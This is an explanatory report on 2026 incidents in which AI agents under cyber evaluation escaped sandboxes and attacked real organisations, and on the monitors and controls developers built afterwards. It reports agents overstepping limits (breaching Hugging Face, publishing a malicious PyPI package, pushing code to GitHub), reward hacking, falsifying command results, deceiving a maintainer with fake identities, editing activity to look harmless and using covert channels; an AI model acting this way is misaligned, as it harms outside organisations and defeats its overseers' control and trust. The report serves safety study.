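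OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. The investigation had started with an alert about activity that played no part in the Hugging Face attack, which had ended six days earlier.

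### Which limits held at Hugging Face

Some of Hugging Face's internal limits worked, including a network rule on its main production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the agents never reached that database, because it accepted connections only over a private link and from approved network addresses. SOC Prime's account draws on Hugging Face's later technical timeline and corrects OpenAI's preliminary disclosure, which had said that the agents breached the production database. The agents did reach a smaller internal database that supported dataset processing. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, they logged in with a fixed password taken from a compromised machine, and Hugging Face's audit log shows that they changed nothing there.

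The protections on the main database and on Hugging Face's code repositories both restricted access by network location. The database's rule held because stolen secrets weren't enough to satisfy it. The repositories' protection was weaker because a stolen key could change the agents' location. The agents stole a key for the company's private network and used it to enrol their outside base, which then counted as inside the network.

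Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) lists several other limits that held. The table combines these accounts with OpenAI's.

| Limit at Hugging Face | Result |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of addresses from which a dataset could load data | Failed: it covered remote addresses but not files on the machine itself |
| Permissions on internal accounts | Failed: one stolen credential gave administrator access to two clusters |
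| Private network around the code repositories | Failed: agents joined it with a stolen key |
| Private link and address allowlist on the main database | Held |
| Access rules on the store of credentials | Held: it denied 84 operations |
| Permissions to change cloud resources | Held: no such request succeeded |
| Rules on automated build scripts | Blocked a malicious script, though agents did get a build job to send a network signal |
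| Protection of the released code | Held: no malicious change reached it |

The entry on build scripts combines two accounts that don't fully match. Intelliway reports that a policy blocked the malicious script, whereas OpenAI says that the agents triggered an automated job that sent a signal over the network. These may have been separate attempts. According to both accounts, the agents' changes never made it into Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

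The limits that held considerably reduced how far the damage spread. An attacker who could alter popular models on Hugging Face might have harmed many other organisations. But these limits were a second line of defence, and the agents had obtained a great deal before reaching them.

### Impossible tasks and persistence

The agents seem to have tested the boundary mainly because they couldn't solve their tasks inside it. In OpenAI's testing, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

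Some unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But ExploitGym's creators acknowledge that some of their tasks may have no solution, because it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness in a program can be used to attack it. On the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader cited the METR and Redwood report's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness, and argued that developers should retire the benchmark. The estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes get a correct answer by another route.

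OpenAI also let the agents work for a very long time, in some cases using far more reasoning than its products allow. The prototype rarely gave up on an impossible task, though a less persistent model might have. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to turn to methods outside the task, such as probing the sandbox and joining the message board.

Agents looked for another way to pass because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't excuse the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented this incident, but a company that deploys such a model can't guarantee that every customer's request will be possible.

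### What training had rewarded

In reinforcement learning, AI companies train models on practice tasks and reward successful results, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. If the software that scores a task accepts an answer obtained by cheating, the model learns to cheat, which is called reward hacking.

OpenAI found several examples in the prototype's training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no option to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine and change the timestamp, and also received a reward.

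OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the prototype. Agents were especially likely to probe when their tools or internet access weren't working as expected. Cheating in general also increased, though most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project.

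The message board had a similar origin. OpenAI trained its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to leaving notes in places not meant for them. Unauthorised communication didn't become much more common during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

Some of this training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were both open, so the insecure environment did lasting damage to the model's behaviour. OpenAI could fix the known flaws in Artifactory, but the model had already been rewarded for finding such flaws. When the evaluations restarted on 7 July, the model found another within a day.

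### What METR and Redwood Research found

The agents that misbehaved were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in its experiments. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

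The agents divided up work, appointed coordinators and persuaded some agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. While it was active, one agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. This cooperation makes it harder to judge the risk by testing one agent at a time, because a discovery by any agent could immediately help hundreds of others.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, disagree somewhat and conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that scored the test worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer and reject it. They looked for a way to fool this check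 and hoped that Hugging Face held useful information about it.

The agents attacked a real company to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. They could have submitted the answers they already had. Their mistake was understandable, because the published ExploitGym code does penalise such answers, as a LessWrong reader pointed out. If the investigators are right about the agents' motive, storing the answers more securely would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

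Some agents also falsified the results of their own commands, and these false results appeared in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The examples the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at automated scorers rather than people, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI and the investigators are referring to different records.

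The investigation was only partly independent. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and could not run the prototype themselves. OpenAI was allowed to redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the redactions affected nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse it. Critics on LessWrong noted that the analysing models sometimes described the agents' conduct too generously. The estimates of scale are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motive, because counting messages requires less judgement.

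### Would production safeguards have helped?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made such an incident much less likely. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. With the system prompt and harness used in production, the rate could be more than 100 times lower than with the simpler prompts used for research models.

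That would be a very large effect for a fairly easy change. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it designed the test after seeing what went wrong. Its report doesn't include the underlying rates or the number of runs. OpenAI credits the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also says the rate "can" fall this much, which could describe the best result rather than a typical one.

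Even if the figure is accurate, its effect on a large group of agents is uncertain and can't be determined by testing agents individually. If a 100-fold reduction applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would remain. Seven could still do serious damage, since one agent found the 14 credentials and later developed the malicious dataset. But so few agents might never have found each other or had enough time to get as far as the 700 did.

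OpenAI also tried its automatic review system, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent takes it. On records from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Blocking even one essential step might have stopped a particular agent. But these agents had days to try alternatives, and a recorded run can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

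The evidence on classifiers is even weaker. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk outputs as unsafe. This is unsurprising, because ExploitGym's exercises require the kind of output the classifiers are meant to block, so the classifiers would probably have stopped the legitimate exercises as well as the attack.

Instructions about scope don't have this drawback, since a model can develop an attack on its assigned target while obeying an order to leave everything else alone. ExploitGym's own instructions seem to have been less helpful. A LessWrong reader noted that agents were told they would fail if they used an unintended method, which gave them a reason to disguise how they got their answers. OpenAI's test gives some reason to think that an explicit prohibition on touching outside systems might work better.

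Finally, OpenAI claims that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because about 60 hours passed between the first message on the new board on 8 July and the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July. The agents also wrote openly about cheating and deception in their reasoning, which should have made them relatively easy to catch. At the time, OpenAI mostly used this kind of monitoring on internal coding work rather than on research tests.

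But OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of these behaviours, so the monitor's success on the same incident doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of misconduct. The report also doesn't give the number of false alarms the monitor raises, and frequent ones could produce something like the approval fatigue seen in Claude Code.

On 27 June, staff received an alert but let the evaluation continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under that rule, the June run would probably have stopped two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

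## Cyber tests in which models had live internet access

OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary to reach Hugging Face, but in several other tests in 2026, models attacked real organisations using a route to the internet they already had. The testers had also turned off the developers' classifiers, so little except the models' own training protected outsiders.

### A misunderstanding about the network

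OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July 2026, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

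All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that creates cyber tests for AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the environment's setup, and the machines Claude used were connected to the open internet.

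The boundary around the tests clearly failed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every network path beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped expose the mistake sooner. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to carry out an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

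### How three models responded

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July disclosure, took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the site was real but continued, downloading users' records and deleting an account. Opus 4.7 attacked this company in four runs. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

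Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and tried hard to register an account, including by looking for money to pay for a phone number.

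Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them. Those sandboxes therefore limited the damage, although one scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

The third model was an internal research prototype, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment shut down the model's target after 24 hours, so the model searched for it elsewhere. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, classified the system as out of scope and stopped.

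In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had behaved best. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. Anthropic changed its view in September. When researchers replayed the prototype's run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would take about 180 more actions on average before stopping. Anthropic notes that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might never stop.

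The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so, the model's only proper way to stop, didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and, between attempts, broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this case less worrying because the model tried to stop, but that didn't reduce the harm to the organisation.

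### What "you have no internet access" does to a model's judgement

The prompt falsely said that there was no internet access, so the models could conclude that any working website was part of the exercise, however real it looked. Test designers also add realistic details on purpose, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a target is real. The false statement led Opus 4.7 to a different mistake. It accepted that the company was real, but assumed that the company must have agreed to take part because the model could reach its site from the exercise network.

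Anthropic tested how much context had distorted the models' reading of the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. For the prototype, in the period when it was weighing the question, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could recognise a real system, but were much worse at it while working on a task.

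The prompt was probably only part of the cause. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm most often just after it committed to publishing the package, in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. This fell to about 15% within 200 actions, though the prompt hadn't changed. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and suggests that models may also tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Tools that examine a model's internal activity found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic doesn't consider them conclusive.

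Anthropic's replays also show what kind of information made the models stop.

| Model | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that a server was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
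| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Still engaged the site in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, mostly just reading |
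| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Engaged it in 0% |
| Research prototype | Permission to end the task if the environment failed | Gave up in 100%, within four turns of losing its target |

Clear instructions worked well in these tests, unlike hints. A tester could easily state which systems are in scope and give the model a working way to quit. But the reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect after three turns, and these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

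The replays also have limits. Researchers started them partway through a run, often after the model had begun misbehaving, and another model generated the responses to the tested model's later actions. Because the researchers changed what the model saw during the run, the replays don't isolate the effect of the original statement about internet access.

### A training choice that made Mythos 5 worse

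Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks it couldn't legitimately complete, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second wasn't trained on these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Training can therefore improve restraint considerably, but the removal of those tasks shows that a developer can easily weaken it without noticing.

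### Whether other conduct safeguards would have helped

The classifiers that Anthropic uses to block hacking in its public models would have stopped all three July incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. As with ExploitGym, a test run with these classifiers on would therefore be of little use for measuring hacking ability.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the prototype's. Auto mode allows legitimate exercises, and the prototype's attack looked too much like one.

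Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads transcripts afterward, including the model's reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Auto mode avoids this problem because its classifier never sees Claude's explanations. But the monitor caught the prototype only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Hiding the reasoning would therefore help when it wrongly excuses the model's actions, but would make harm harder to detect when the reasoning describes it.

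Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch all of these behaviours. Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents, so its claim has the same weakness as OpenAI's claim about its improved monitoring.

### Cases at Meta and Google

Other developers had similar problems. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark, disclosed in August, among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during testing and then stopped. In each case, the model recognised the problem only after the break-in, which a working boundary would have prevented.

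### The UK AI Security Institute's deliberate test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with these models, and that the agents needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

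AISI tested seven models on two simulated company networks, in 122 runs total. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent failed with the intended methods, then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there belonged to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and, when the maintainer objected, created fake identities to persuade the maintainer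 that the code was safe.

The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the incidents at Irregular. One agent in the AISI test left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone or to cooperate.

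The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, prevented harm. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and only because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team was relying on general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of noticing the activity.

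AISI identified several causes besides the model. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the problem. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction.

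In October, Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of the GitHub attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Infobae reports that the rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be hurt. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

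This fits the package incident, where a warning had much less effect once the model had taken further steps. It also suggests that the false statement about internet access at Irregular can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 kept treating real people as part of a simulation in a test that deliberately included the internet.

According to Kumari, AISI found that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, as Mythos 5 tried to do on PyPI and GitHub.

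AISI says it will add finer network controls to its simulated networks, introduce live monitoring that can block actions outside the scope of a test, and require staff to justify internet access each time rather than allow it by default. Anthropic has paused some external cyber evaluations, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give AISI its newest model before release. If developers respond to such incidents by withholding models, outside testers will have fewer chances to find this behaviour before customers do.

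### What the rates can and can't show

The table compares the main measurements. Each counts something slightly different, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Test | What testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Runs with any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 (21%); GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 (3%); five other models: 0 of 44 |
| Anthropic, simulated hacking exercise with no solution in scope | Runs with a severely harmful action | Mythos 5: 82%; Mythos 5.1: 33%; Opus 5: 31%; Sonnet 5: 12% |
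| Anthropic, simulated coding tasks that require crossing a boundary | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | Sonnet 4.6: 70%; Mythos 5: 59%; Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |

The samples of live runs are small. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35, which gives roughly 0.5% to 15%. These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models had fewer than nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

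The 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review don't provide a better rate. That total counts runs where Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it faced an impossible task with a real target within reach, so dividing the six bad runs by it would make the behaviour look extremely rare.

Test design also makes a large difference. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of AISI's live runs and 82% of Anthropic's simulated ones. Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and says the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The models also justified their harmful actions by claiming that the environment or the people in it were fake. That is true in a simulation, so their actions there are weaker evidence of what they would do to a real company.

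A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Repeating the same simulations can't easily settle this disagreement.

These figures do not estimate how often a customer's agent will attack someone, because customers normally use models with classifiers running and few ask for a hacking exercise. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its own coding results give some reason to doubt this, since Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in more than half of the runs even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

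Another set of incidents, on live government websites, also involved ordinary tasks. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to work out where a photo was taken. The model found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. In another test, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while practising tasks on random web pages. Anthropic has since dropped some of these tests, moved others offline and heavily restricted what its models can do with their web-fetching tool.

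## OpenAI's stricter controls on research and on Astra's development

The attack on Hugging Face came out of research tests that involved no customers, so safeguards that start at a model's release could not have prevented it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, already covered models still in development. OpenAI created it to plan its response as models gained dangerous skills in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The relevant capability levels are High and Critical.

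OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

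The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, approved of the original version's separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that safeguards have to start before release because an unauthorised action requires only a capable model connected to tools, and models use tools throughout training and testing. Misuse also requires a malicious person with access to the model, which few outsiders have before release. A model in development is also riskier to run because it may not have finished its safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

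Accounts differ on what the framework requires of OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause development at the Critical level, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes a commitment to slow development until the right safeguards are in place. OpenAI's actions were closer to the second description, because it paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls.

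### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra. The model was not involved in the July attack. On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. It began tightening its controls immediately, without waiting for a firm result. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, which it had never given a model before.

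Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. But Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

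The browser result also matters for containing Astra, because a model that can escape a browser's sandbox may well be able to escape its own test environment. The Critical rating is therefore partly a warning that OpenAI's test environments may not contain Astra.

### The August controls

On 7 August OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It gave more detail on 18 August and in its technical report on the July incident. Most of the measures correspond to specific failures between May and July.

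| What failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Agents took control of the machine around their container | High-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine |
| The package service gave agents a route to the internet | High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or through another service, beyond a cache of web content |
| Getting past one vulnerable service was enough to get out | One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and a separate set surrounds the wider cluster |
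| A shared credential let agents leave messages for each other | Accounts hold fewer permanent permissions, and OpenAI removes, replaces or restricts shared services |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring mostly covered internal coding | Monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false |

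The stronger sandboxes also cover software that handles a model's output, such as a program that opens a file an agent has written. Hugging Face's data-processing machines were vulnerable to attack through the data they handled, and a company's own test software could be too.

Two network barriers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing, both would fail together once in 10,000 cases, but a mistake common to both would remove most of that benefit. OpenAI therefore wants separate firewalls at the two levels, and technical controls that stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules.

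The cache is a weak point in this plan. Agents had escaped through OpenAI's earlier web cache on 26 May, and the August design still let high-risk work use a cached service when a task needed one. Some other research could use the same service to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval. OpenAI had reduced the number of shared services that agents could attack but hadn't eliminated them.

Weight encryption guards against theft, which becomes more dangerous at the Critical level because a stolen model could attack well-protected systems. It doesn't address any of the July failures.

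### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

The new monitoring has several stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of its actions. Checking everything with the most powerful reviewer would be far more expensive.

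OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to deal with the most serious alerts. The combined hour is short compared with the July attack, in which agents took up to 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face machine to control of several clusters. But an agent could do damage within minutes, so OpenAI is also working on a system to end a test automatically if staff don't respond.

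Part of this monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting its real aims. Fortune cited research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that the reasoning doesn't always do so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI tested the monitoring system by replaying records of the July incident. In the replay, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But agents had first reached the internet about three days before the breach. The timing suggests that the system reacted to the takeover of the virtual machine on 9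 July and may not have raised an alert for the earlier internet access.

### What the controls cost

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Much of the work on Astra had still not resumed by 18 August. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first.

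OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned frontier run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Fortune describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls this a substantial compute tax. Monitoring would be a smaller share of all the computing in a training run, since a run also uses processors to update the model.

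A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. OpenAI has since said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, but it hasn't published an estimate of how large the disadvantage was.

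The delay to Astra was still fairly short. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release 25 days after its first warning about the model.

### The network breach of 20 September

The new controls failed 23 days after the large run restarted. An internal research model had been asked to identify the author of a blog post, and it sent questions to a public chatbot through a misconfigured name look-up (DNS) service. DNS translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and this service was forwarding requests to the public internet.

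The egress control failed first. In August, OpenAI said it had designed its network so that a single compromised service could not open a route to the internet. In September, one badly configured service opened such a route, so the second barrier evidently didn't cover it.

Monitoring worked much better than in July, when OpenAI's investigation began 11 days after agents reached the internet. This time the system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and according to BusinessToday a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to. Staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, roughly two hours past the 30-minute limit for serious alerts.

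OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers and limited look-ups to approved names and types of request. It also decided not to resume training that model, to avoid relying on one that had already practised getting round a network limit, as the prototype had before the July attack.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its most capable models after the September breach. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

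OpenAI now runs frontier training and most tests without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, in which agents can still practise searching and using websites. Agents keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with other authorised agents. OpenAI says the policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but does not say what those safeguards would have to achieve.

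The new environment isn't fully air-gapped, since staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. But a model that learns from stored pages doesn't need a service that fetches new ones on request, the kind agents had repeatedly exploited. However, stored pages can't reproduce everything on a changing website, so models may get less useful practice.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure (red-teaming). It used its models with the strongest hacking skills and gave them code and configuration details, which made the test harder to pass than if the attackers had started with nothing. The agents escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and found routes to the live internet. Some also communicated across the isolation boundary through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

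One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An organisation that had installed every official update would still have been vulnerable.

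OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that monitors would detect but staff might be slow to close, as in September.

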